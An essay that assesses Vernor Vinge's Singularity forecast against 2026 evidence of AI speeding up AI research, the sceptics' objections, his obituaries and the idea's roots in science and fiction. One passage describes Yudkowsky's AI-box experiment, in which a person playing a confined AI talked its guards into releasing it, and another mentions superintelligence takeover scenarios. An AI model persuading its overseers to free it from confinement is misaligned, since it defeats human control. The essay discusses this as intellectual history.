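The best evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. METR used the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the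 acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

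Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The secrecy matters because the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. TheZvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

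Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, those who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers using AI tools took 19 per cent longer over their work but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much the tools help.

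Even a true doubling of pace would not amount to a runaway. If an index that had been rising by 10 points a year began rising by 19 every year, progress would have moved to a faster steady rate. In a runaway, the yearly gain would keep growing, from 19 to perhaps 36 and then 68. One year of data after October 2025 is too little to distinguish the two. Published estimates did rise during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and then METR's 1.9. But the last increase came from adding new internal models to the data, so the three figures are not separate measurements of a growing speed.

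Epoch AI found a similar ambiguity in public data. On three of its four measures, progress since 2023 has clearly been faster than a single straight line would suggest. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several upward-bending curves also fitted individual measures well.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. TheZvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. This would put the start of a possible runaway well within Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. Todd's projection is worth watching but too uncertain to plan around, because it relies on an index that Anthropic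 rates with its own AI and has published for only a few months.

### The sceptics' case

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that no intelligence explosion was imminent. Noah Smith summarises his reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and further acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power. There was also no sign yet that progress had accelerated.

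METR's report two months later seriously weakened the last of these points, at least for Anthropic. It did not undermine the others. METR's sources said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, as Naam would expect. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each further unit costs more. Under those conditions, a company can double its pace for a few years if investors keep paying, but not indefinitely.

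The economist John Quiggin asks whether they will keep paying. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be twenty years away. Most of the piece is a review he wrote in 2005 of a book by Ray Kurzweil. Its main argument concerns the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases of computing rise when the price falls by one per cent.

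Suppose the price of computing halves ten times, to about a thousandth of what it was. If the elasticity of demand is 1, people buy about a thousand times as much and spend the same amount. If it is 1.5, their spending grows 32-fold, and if it is 0.5, their spending shrinks to 1/32 of what it was. Small differences in elasticity determine whether computing takes over the economy or becomes a minor expense. Quiggin observes that the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so computing has kept a roughly constant share of the economy while its power has grown enormously.

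Quiggin (2026) returned to the argument on 29 November in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He thought AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave most other fields largely unaffected, and that the boom in data centres would then stop abruptly. He found this "a bit more plausible" than a takeover of the economy, though he said nobody could be sure. The result would resemble Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, in which manufacturers stop improving chips because customers no longer want better ones.

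Quiggin's argument is about how much AI will matter to the economy, and it gives little reason to expect superhuman AI at one date rather than another. He recognises that demand for superhuman AI, if it became possible, could differ greatly from past demand for computing. The word "postponed" is also premature, since Vinge's deadline is still four years away.

Surveys of experts mostly give later dates than Vinge's. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For automating every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. The two questions are so similar that a gap of 69 years suggests the researchers had no settled view.

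Forecasts about acceleration were cautious too. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would run three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, gave it 8 per cent. A little over a year after the survey, METR's best estimate of the acceleration was closer to twofold, which should probably raise those odds. It doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, because it was below threefold and used a different measure.

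### The smaller predictions

Vinge also expected that, as the Singularity approached, automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" finally arrived. He was right about the type of work, since machines now write software and prove theorems, which in 1993 were jobs for highly educated people. The evidence for his unemployment prediction is much weaker. Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report that large employers were planning to add staff again, partly because AI had proved costly and limited. Hiring plans are weaker evidence than employment statistics, but they give no indication that only a tiny elite still does productive work.

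He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, he recalled, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He gave no way to measure how fast ideas spread, so nobody can score the prediction properly. His own idea is a counterexample of sorts, because it took more than thirty years to get from a column in *Omni* to chief executives' public statements. But he also predicted that the idea would become commonplace as the singularity approached, and it largely has.

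Vinge's last prediction was that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers. It hasn't happened, so the only evidence so far comes from smaller surprises. According to TheZvi, METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

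In another respect, developers are much less surprised than Vinge imagined. They measure how much of their research AI performs, publish thresholds for danger and argue in public about how close they are. OpenAI has announced a target of March 2028 for a model that can do AI research. Vinge pictured researchers stumbling on a mind that woke up without warning. If one appears before the end of 2030, its makers may be surprised by when it appears and what it does, but they will have spent years trying to build it.

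## How has Vinge been reassessed since his death in 2024?

David Brin, a science fiction writer and close friend of Vinge's, announced his death on Facebook on 20 March 2024. He also wrote a blog post calling Vinge "the Man with Lamps on His Brows". In the passages that the news site File 770 reprinted, Brin remembered Vinge as a storyteller and didn't mention the Singularity. He joked that some people accused Vinge of the grievous sin of optimism. Brin admired how Vinge's characters often solve one problem and then face a new one. Vinge would ask, "What if we succeed? Do you think that will be the end of it?" This fits *A Deepness in the Sky*, where even a successful rescue leads back towards disaster.

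Others remembered Vinge for warning about the singularity. Popular Science's headline, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*, presented the warning as his main achievement. San Juan, in *Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), cyberspace pioneering sci-fi author*, put cyberspace first and the warning second. The 1993 essay supports descriptions of Vinge as both an optimist and an alarmist, but each description leaves out half of the essay.

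The obituaries are less independent than they look, since Popular Science, TheWrap and the New York Times all repeat Brin's sentence about "tales of plausible tomorrows".

### Novelist, prophet or teacher

Richard Sandomir's obituary for the Times, which Artdaily reprinted, begins with "True Names" and its early version of cyberspace, then turns to artificial intelligence. Sandomir was the most direct about whether Vinge had been right, writing that the thirty-year prediction "has not come true", though AI had advanced far enough for some people to fear that it would replace them. He also quoted a 2000 radio interview in which Vinge said that computers would become as intellectually powerful as people, "assuming someone can program them".

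Science fiction publications differed on whether to mention Vinge's fiction or the Singularity first. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) mentioned the Singularity first. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's news notice called him a master of space opera and then a "prophet of the Singularity". His British publisher, Orion, also puts the space operas first.

In *Vernor Vinge Has Left The Galaxy* (2024), the novelist Michael Swanwick, whose *Vacuum Flowers* Vinge had cited in the 1993 essay, expected people to remember Vinge best for the Singularity. But he too thought they should celebrate Vinge chiefly for his novels. Brad Templeton, a friend who had worked with Vinge on an electronic edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, went further in *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024*. He acknowledged that others might write better prose, but thought nobody equalled Vinge at exploring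 world-shaking ideas.

Readers in politics and technology remembered Vinge for the parts of his work they had found useful. CoinDesk's *Remembering ‘True Names’ Author Vernor Vinge* (2024) called him a "cypherpunk writer" who had been prophetic about AI and cryptocurrency, although he never joined the cypherpunks' mailing list. Grossberg's *The late great Vernor Vinge* (2024), published on the Libertarian Futurist Society's website on what would have been his 80th birthday, praised his fiction as prescient. A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the dangers of AI, marked his death by reproducing part of the technology site Ars Technica's obituary.

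People wrote much less about Vinge as a teacher. San Diego State University lists him among its emeritus professors, with service from 1972 to 2000. A former student who took assembly language with him called him a great teacher in the comments at File 770. Another reader had gone to a talk about asteroids at a MATLAB conference because the "V. Vinge" on the programme might be the novelist. Even his former colleague John Carroll told the Times that other people could have done Vinge's teaching, but that his novels and ideas were "irreplaceable".

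### What the obituaries got wrong

Locus wrote that the 1993 essay "introduced the concept" of the Singularity, but Vinge had already written about it in a 1983 column in *Omni*, and Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines dates from 1965. The mistake was easy to avoid, since Reactor's *Vernor Vinge, 1944—2024* (2024) pointed readers to the column. Reactor also quoted the novelist John Scalzi, who more cautiously placed Vinge "among the first" to write about the idea.

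LessWrong's notice was titled *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term technological singularity*, and several others repeated the claim. It is defensible if it means that Vinge gave the word its present sense, but Ulam had used "singularity" for a break in human history in his recollection of von Neumann, 25 years before Vinge's *Omni* column.

Some of Vinge's admirers gave von Neumann too much credit. Swanwick wrote that Vinge took von Neumann's "then-obscure idea" and made it a household word. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, named von Neumann as the first person to imagine that thinking machines might rapidly build better ones. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, doesn't mention thinking machines, and credit for that argument belongs to I. J. Good. In the autumn of 2026, *Is This the Singularity?* still presented the remark as Vinge's inspiration, although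 Vinge recalled looking for precursors only after NASA had asked him for a talk.

These mistakes affect how readers understand the idea's origin. Anyone who starts with the NASA essay or von Neumann will see a scientific idea that a novelist later made famous. Sandomir also gave it a technical origin, in Vinge's work with computers at San Diego State. None of these accounts traces the idea to "Bookworm, Run!" or mentions Vinge's complaint in *Omni* that the Singularity was spoiling novelists' plots. Smith came closer to this history when he wrote that the fiction was what really made Vinge "the father of the Singularity".

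Other errors were smaller. TheWrap credited Vinge with popularising the word "cyberspace", which William Gibson coined. The Libertarian Futurist Society dated the Hall of Fame award for "True Names" to 2004, but it won in 2007; the 2004 winner was "The Ungoverned". In the Times, Vinge's editor James Frenkel appears to say that the "singularities" in *A Fire Upon the Deep* are superintelligent beings, but Vinge called those beings Powers.

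### The year of *Rainbows End*

In 2024, the Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog compared *Rainbows End*, which is set in 2025, with reality. It credited Vinge with predicting widespread wireless broadband, small payments of the kind Uber handles, and hackers who track people through their devices. It said augmented-reality goggles, driverless cars and a cure for Alzheimer's disease had yet to arrive. This slightly understated the progress on driverless cars, since Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers in parts of San Francisco and Phoenix. Max More gave Vinge greater credit and thought the novel's world was "very nearly here".

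Any such score is hard to interpret, because some of the people building the technology had read the book. According to Templeton, the leaders of Google Glass, an early attempt at computerised spectacles, gave copies of *Rainbows End* to their team. He also took Vinge to Google to meet them and ride in a self-driving car. If smart glasses eventually succeed, Vinge will deserve some credit, partly for predicting them and partly for influencing the engineers. But Google Glass failed with the public, so the engineers' enthusiasm was not enough to make the prediction come true.

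In 2025 *Reason* published articles about Vinge's FBI file, which the government had declassified that February. They present him primarily as a libertarian and an opponent of surveillance. The print version, *Inside Vernor Vinge's FBI File* (2025), describes "True Names" as a story about hackers who fight a corrupt and incompetent government. But the protagonist, Pollack, spends most of the novella working for that government, under duress, against a more dangerous enemy. The article also dates *The Peace War* to 1985, a year late, and repeats the mistaken claim that the novel made the case for anarcho-capitalism.

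### A famous word and a less famous man

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The remark brought Vinge's word to a large audience, but not necessarily his name. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* introduced its list with the remark, credited Ray Kurzweil with making the idea seem feasible, and mentioned Vinge only as the author of one of the seven books, *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

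The meaning of "singularity" has also loosened. Mental Floss cites an IBM definition of it as the moment when technological growth starts to escape human control. Vinge's definition requires a machine that surpasses people overall, but someone could argue that IBM's version has already happened without claiming that such a machine exists. Altman's remark is therefore easier to defend if he didn't mean what Vinge meant, and it is little help in judging whether Vinge was right.

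Swanwick seems to have been right that Vinge made the singularity a household word. The Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog also seems to have been right that Vinge himself "was never going to be a household name", because his writing belonged so thoroughly to science fiction fandom.

### Smith's second essay

In 2024, Smith wrote that Vinge's essays contained practically every idea that people who worry about AI or want to speed it up still argue over. This was too generous, since Vinge said very little about how to give a machine good aims. In November 2026, Smith still called Vinge possibly his favourite science fiction author, but doubted that an intelligence explosion was the right thing to argue about.

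One of Smith's reasons was that slowing down would achieve little. If a threshold for an explosion exists, halving the pace of development doubles the time left before developers reach it. By Smith's rough figures, an explosion due in 2028 would come in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he quoted Vinge's argument that competition makes a halt impossible. Smith was slightly more hopeful than Vinge, since he thought sufficiently frightened people could manage a slowdown.

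The arithmetic is right, but it also means that halving the pace doubles the time left to prepare. Smith replied that AI safety research would fall behind as soon as an intelligence explosion began. That supports a slowdown, because it is a reason to do as much of the research as possible beforehand. His argument is stronger if safety researchers need the most advanced models, because delaying the models would then delay the research too.

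Smith also argued that an explosion might be hard to distinguish from the current rapid, steady progress, which he expected to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. This is close to Vinge's own view, because Vinge defined the Singularity by the arrival of superhuman intelligence, however long that took. Smith described the Singularity in Vinge's stories as an almost instantaneous explosion, but the novels mostly keep the event out of sight. Vinge would have disagreed that the speed hardly matters, because he considered a slow transition much safer.

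### His critics

Critics disagree about the quality of the fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in an entry updated in September 2026, finds an "essential chill" in Vinge's vision and says that he risked "the worst of genre sillinesses" while remaining "dangerously acute". It criticises his heroes' seemingly paranormal powers for making *The Peace War* and its sequel feel less original. But it praises his foresight, especially in "The Accomplice" (1967), in which someone steals time on a mainframe computer to make an animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. Smith, by contrast, thought Vinge gave his characters an emotional depth that very few science fiction writers could match. The two judgements may be compatible, since an author can put sympathetic characters in an indifferent universe.

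Smith's 2024 tribute also makes the best case that Vinge's fiction was wiser than his essay. Smith joked that *The Peace War* was "Real Business Cycles: The Novel". Real business cycle theory treats new technology as coming from outside the economy, much as the Tinkers' inventions seem to come from their garages. He called *A Deepness in the Sky* "Endogenous Growth Theory: The Novel", after the theory that innovation depends on what a society invests in it, because the spiders' inventors need money and support from the military. The 1993 essay is closer to the first novel, since Vinge wrote it as if progress would continue whatever governments did.

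Smith probably oversimplified Vinge's change of mind. Smith described the military in *Rainbows End* as the essential guardian of peaceful progress, yet the novel's villain is the head of an intelligence service who wants to control people's minds for their own protection. As a novelist, Vinge could also imagine stagnation in one book and runaway progress in another without saying which he expected, while in the essay he committed himself to dates.

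The more serious charge is that Vinge's influence did harm. In 1994 May worried that gifted people who expected the Singularity would neglect duller but necessary work. In 2026 the stronger worry was fatalism. Karpf's objection to treating the future of AI as inevitable applies to Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can. A developer who believes a rival will build superhuman AI anyway has less reason to hold back, and if enough developers believe this, they could make it come true.

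Vinge's admirers unintentionally strengthen this charge. *Reason* called his essay "a guiding idea of the modern tech industry", and if that is true, the essay must have contributed to the industry's fatalism as well as its ambition. But *Reason* didn't identify any decision that a company made because of the essay, and developers have plenty of other reasons to race, including profit and fear of foreign rivals. The claims that Vinge did harm and that he shaped the industry both lack evidence that the essay changed what companies did.

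### New documents or better machines?

Historians have some new material. The FBI file shows what agents suspected in the early 1980s but adds almost nothing about how Vinge's ideas developed. The Online Archive of California describes a collection of his letters, convention programmes and a floppy disk, though most of the letters are from writers and publishers asking his opinion of their books. His working notes for *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which Templeton published with the electronic edition, may be more useful for studying how he thought, but they have been available since the 1990s.

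Progress in AI explains the renewed attention much better. Smith is a useful test because he wrote about Vinge as an admirer both times. In 2024 he mainly wanted people to read the novels. By 2026 he was using a passage from the 1993 essay to argue about what governments and companies should do, and the new evidence he discussed concerned AI research, not Vinge. Smith is only one writer, but there is a similar example among the sceptics. When Quiggin reposted his old review of Kurzweil's book in October 2026, he left its one sentence about Vinge unchanged and explained that he had found the review with AI's help.

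## Does Vinge's singularity belong to science, to science fiction, or to both?

Several of Vinge's obituaries overstated the scientific origins of his idea of the singularity, and even better-informed writers disagree about where it came from. Some place it in a line of scientific argument that runs from von Neumann and Good to present-day philosophers. Others treat it as science fiction, or as a religion without God. A few scholars think science and fiction have both shaped it so thoroughly that nobody can separate the two.

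### Von Neumann, Good and the philosophers

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins with Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, then says that Good first stated the hypothesis clearly and that Vinge discussed it "in a little more detail". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list earlier discussions of what human-level machines might lead to. Of the ten works they list up to 1993, Good wrote four, Alan Turing two and Vinge one.

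On this view, Vinge publicised an argument that would be just as good without him. The best evidence for this view is the debate that Chalmers started in 2010. His paper drew 26 published responses, from writers including nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. By Chalmers's rough count in his reply, about four wholeheartedly endorsed the singularity and about seven wholeheartedly rejected it. Three of those seven attacked his premises in detail. Academics usually treat arguments this way, and nobody needed to know Vinge's stories to take part.

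But the idea they were debating was mostly Good's. Chalmers cites Yudkowsky's three schools: accelerating change, associated with Kurzweil; the event horizon, with Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, with Good. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion. Vinge's own contribution, the claim that people living before the singularity can't understand what comes after it, is not part of that definition. The idea's scientific history therefore looks continuous partly because its historians keep what Vinge shared with Good and leave out the rest. Muehlhauser and Salamon's list even includes a 1984 work by Minsky that is almost certainly his afterword to Vinge's "True Names".

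Other writers give Vinge too much credit. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) traces the warning that AI will cause human extinction back to Vinge's 1983 column, and presents recursive self-improvement as his proposed mechanism. The passage it quotes predicts a world beyond our understanding and mentions neither extinction nor self-improvement. Good had already described the mechanism, and robots had destroyed their makers in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*

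### The rapture of the nerds

In Ken MacLeod's science fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character dismisses the singularity as the Rapture for nerds, a reference to some Protestants' belief that God will suddenly lift the faithful up to heaven. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used a version of the joke as the title of their comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012). Science fiction writers promoted the idea of the singularity, but they also did much to spread the best-known insult to it.

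Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, groups Vinge with Kurzweil and Moravec as creators of an "eschatological vision", one about the end of history. He argues that engineers absorb science fiction when young and then try to build what it describes, whether or not the ideas are sound. He also thinks companies benefit when people believe exaggerated claims about AI. His most substantial objection is that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but never explains how one would come to exist.

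Vinge's 1993 essay gives some support to the religious comparison. He wrote of "transcendental events" and "benevolent gods", and he ended the main text by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Bostrom tries to separate the singularity hypothesis from an eschatological version, which he traces from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to the physicist Frank Tipler. Vinge did not separate them, and he cited a book by Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow for the hope that a mind might live as long as the universe.

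The comparison to the Rapture fits Vinge's forecast less well. The Rapture saves believers because they believe, whereas Vinge promised believers nothing and thought everyone might die. He also gave dates and described what people would see if he was wrong. Grba's definition of the singularity as a "benevolent" merging of human and machine intelligence describes Kurzweil's hopes much better than Vinge's fears.

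Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), extend the criticism to seven movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe, Rationalists try to reason with less bias, effective altruists look for ways to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in their members and values, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and have driven the race to build general AI.

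Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, give some support to the part about eugenics. They trace modern transhumanism to two British socialist scientists of the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Haldane attacked mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to justify class and racial inequality, but he also wanted to encourage "persons of exceptional ability" to have children. This history also counts against tracing transhumanism to science fiction alone, since its founders were working scientists. It is weaker evidence about Vinge, because none of his thirty sources is by Haldane or Bernal or about eugenics. Any influence they had on him would have to be indirect, perhaps through Stapledon.

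In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, argues that technology billionaires have mistaken science fiction for a plan and hope that it will save them from death. He also points out that exponential trends end. That objection is worth answering, and its strength doesn't depend on whether Vinge wrote fiction.

A related criticism is that fear of AI is transhumanist hope in disguise. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruists inverted transhumanism's optimism and stressed safety and existential risk, while still promoting the same technologies. This may fairly describe how some organisations presented themselves and raised money, but it dates the origin of the fear too late, because Vinge's 1993 essay already expressed both the hope and the fear.

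### Can anyone separate them?

The publisher of *Singularities* (2013), literary scholar Joshua Raulerson's book about singularity fiction, describes the singularity as "a trope conceived in science fiction" that technical writers then adopted. The publisher says the boundary between science and fiction is now dissolving in this area, as novelists and technologists keep influencing each other. In the chapter *Beyond Extropy*, Raulerson shows that the Extropians borrowed from science selectively. They took the idea of entropy as an enemy from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, but ignored his warning that a simple faith in progress was a weakness.

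Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, treats such futures as political stories. She studies plans for freezing the dead, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence, and finds three ways of imagining the change to a posthuman world, each relying on a different liberal idea of who or what makes history. In the one she calls Promethean, it is the individual with unlimited freedom; in the spontaneous, the market that organises everyone's knowledge; and in the scalar, the rational adding-up of people's interests over the long term. Vinge fits the spontaneous type best, since he expected many independent researchers to outdo any central programme. Taillandier's approach helps to explain why certain futures appealed to certain people, but a political story can still contain a testable forecast.

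Damien Broderick (2012), an Australian critic and novelist who responded to Chalmers, calls "what if" the basic opening move of science fiction. In the 1993 essay, Vinge used the same words for the ability that lets people solve problems faster than natural selection can. In his view, then, machines would speed up the same skill he practised as a novelist. This is the closest link between the two halves of his work, although engineers and generals also ask "what if".

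A literary scholar writing for Metanexus gives another reason to take the fiction seriously. She considers science fiction the best place to rethink transhumanist questions, and she examines how families and social institutions, as well as the species, reproduce themselves. Vinge's essay hardly mentions children, but his novel *Rainbows End* shows how wearable computers affect a school and a family. Fiction can therefore reveal what a forecast leaves out, though it doesn't make the forecast more likely.

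Science and science fiction can influence each other without becoming inseparable. A drug company and a university may depend on each other, but an outsider can still check which of them ran a trial. Vinge listed his sources, so the same kind of check is possible here.

### Thirty sources

Vinge listed 30 numbered sources at the end of the 1993 essay. Seventeen are scientific or scholarly works, nine are fiction and four are neither, though five of the 30 are hard to classify.

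| Source | Category | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hannes Alfvén's *The End of Man?* | fiction | Alfvén, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1970, published it under another name, as a history written in the future |
| Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* | scholarly | An engineer's book for general readers about machines that nobody had built |
| I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule | neither | Vinge couldn't find the source, and the nearest article he could name was about extraterrestrials and appeared in *Analog* |
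| Charles Platt's comment | neither | A private remark by a science fiction writer about the record of AI enthusiasts |
| Vinge's *Omni* column | neither | Nonfiction, but partly about the problems of science fiction writers |

Scholarly works are the largest group however a reader sorts these five, and fiction always makes up more than a quarter of the list. Alfvén's book is the best example of mixing science and fiction, because a distinguished physicist wrote a novel to say something about computers. But he used a pen name, which suggests that he wanted readers to distinguish the book from his physics.

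The essay's 17 references make it look better supported than it is. Nine are books, most of them for general readers, and one of the shorter pieces is Ulam's tribute to von Neumann. Many concern side issues, such as electrodes for damaged nerves, computer-generated art and the origin of life in crystals. Only Good's paper argues directly for a runaway, and Vinge cites only Moravec's book for the hardware trend. Four of the others, including the works by Penrose and Searle, give reasons to doubt the forecast. Vinge deserves credit for including them, but they shouldn't be counted as support.

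### Taking the stories out

Vinge carried out part of this test himself. The shorter text on Moravec's website omits several of the references to fiction, which had only illustrated his points, and still contains the same argument for a runaway. His case against bans is based on competition and his case against confinement on a thought experiment, so neither relies on fiction.

Three other claims would be weaker without the fiction. Vinge wrote that recognition of the coming change had spread since the 1960s, and his only remaining cited evidence would be his own column in *Omni*. He would also lose his source for the slow artificial mind, though he could have made that argument without "True Names". The "opaque wall" would be the greatest loss, because the science fiction writers who could no longer imagine the distant future are the only people in the essay who have already felt the Singularity's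 effects. Vinge predicted that other creative people would soon have the same trouble.

Removing the science would damage the essay more than removing the fiction. Without Moravec's hardware trend, Vinge would have no basis for his dates of 2005 to 2030. The essay would also lose Good's statement of the intelligence explosion, which is the clearest it has, and Vinge's fiction has little to replace it. In his reply, Chalmers observes that very few of the stories Broderick discusses contain an intelligence explosion, and that Vinge's own contain less of one than readers might expect. The essay's mechanism and dates come mainly from science, while its sense that the future has become unimaginable comes largely from writing stories.

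### How Yudkowsky found it

Yudkowsky is the clearest case of Vinge's influence. He was born in September 1979 and was writing about the singularity by 1996, so he was 17 at most when he opened the library's copy of *True Names*. The sentence that he said decided his life comes from Vinge's note on "Bookworm, Run!", which explains why Vinge couldn't write a sequel. Yudkowsky therefore found the idea in a piece of nonfiction inside a book of stories, which makes the note perhaps the best support for the view that nobody can separate the science from the fiction.

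In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He initially wanted to hasten the Singularity, and later made its dangers the institute's main concern. Maisonneuve (2010) describes the early institute as essentially an email list called SL4, whose discussions combined "intense anxiety" with excitement. The name stood for Shock Level 4, the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how much strange technology a person can consider calmly.

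Vinge's idea also reached academic philosophy by this route. Chalmers first saw the word "singularity" in 1997 on the website of Yudkowsky, then a teenager who had been reading Vinge. An invitation to the institute's 2009 conference, the Singularity Summit, prompted Chalmers to write his 2010 paper. Vinge therefore influenced the scientific line from Good to Chalmers through Yudkowsky.

Vinge's influence on Moravec is harder to establish, because Moravec published *Mind Children* five years before the essay and supplied Vinge with evidence. Moravec kept a copy of the essay on his website, which shows interest but not influence. Kurzweil's website reprints it as Vinge (1993), *What is the Singularity?*, and describes it as an "academic paper", though it was an invited keynote talk. Chalmers credits the essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* with spreading the term, though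 Kurzweil was more interested in the general acceleration of technology. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter opens *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) with Vinge's thirty-year prediction. His colleague Toby Walsh quotes the same lines in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to argue against them.

Bostrom called the essay "influential" in 2005, but in *Superintelligence* (2014) he avoided the word "singularity", partly because of its "techno-utopian connotations", and preferred Good's "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute had already renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. People who had long taken the idea seriously were giving up Vinge's word, evidently because of how it sounded to critics who compared it to the Rapture.

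### Would Good have been enough?

AI safety researchers could have found most of their basic argument in Good's 1965 paper. It contains the intelligence explosion and, in its condition that the machine be docile, the problem of control. Minsky warned about badly chosen goals without relying on Vinge's forecast. Chalmers remembers advocating an intelligence explosion before he knew the word "singularity". As a graduate student in the early 1990s he felt he had thought of it himself, though he now suspects that Moravec's book influenced him.

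But Chalmers also says that Good's article went largely unappreciated when it appeared, and that most later discussion took place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. People read Vinge in those places. In the 28 years between Good's paper and Vinge's essay, nobody founded an institute to deal with ultraintelligent machines. But computers were far weaker then, so the delay doesn't prove that the field needed a novelist.

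Vinge added to the argument by asking why a much faster mind would stay locked up. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried a human version of this problem, playing a confined AI in typed conversations and persuading two people acting as its guards to let him out. He didn't publish the conversations, so they are weak evidence about real machines, but Good's paper alone might not have suggested the experiment.

Without Vinge, someone would probably still have developed AI safety from Good's argument eventually, perhaps when machine learning began to succeed after 2012. But the field would probably have started later, with different people and under another name. According to Bell and Taillandier, donors have put more than $300 million into AI safety since 2015. If the field had begun a few years later, different people might have been ready to use that money.

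### What an origin can show

Rejecting the Singularity because it came from science fiction is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Accepting it because von Neumann may have thought of it first is the same mistake. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how people discover an idea from how they justify it. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells that features atomic bombs, and the following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The novel may have helped him think of it, but the proof that he was right came from an experiment in Chicago in 1942.

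Probability makes the point more exactly. Suppose someone gives a claim about superhuman machines a 30 per cent chance of being true. Novelists would probably write about such machines whether or not anyone could build them, so the existence of the novels should leave the figure at 30. Now suppose a certain experimental result would appear 60 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. Seeing that result should raise the figure to

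(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56 per cent.

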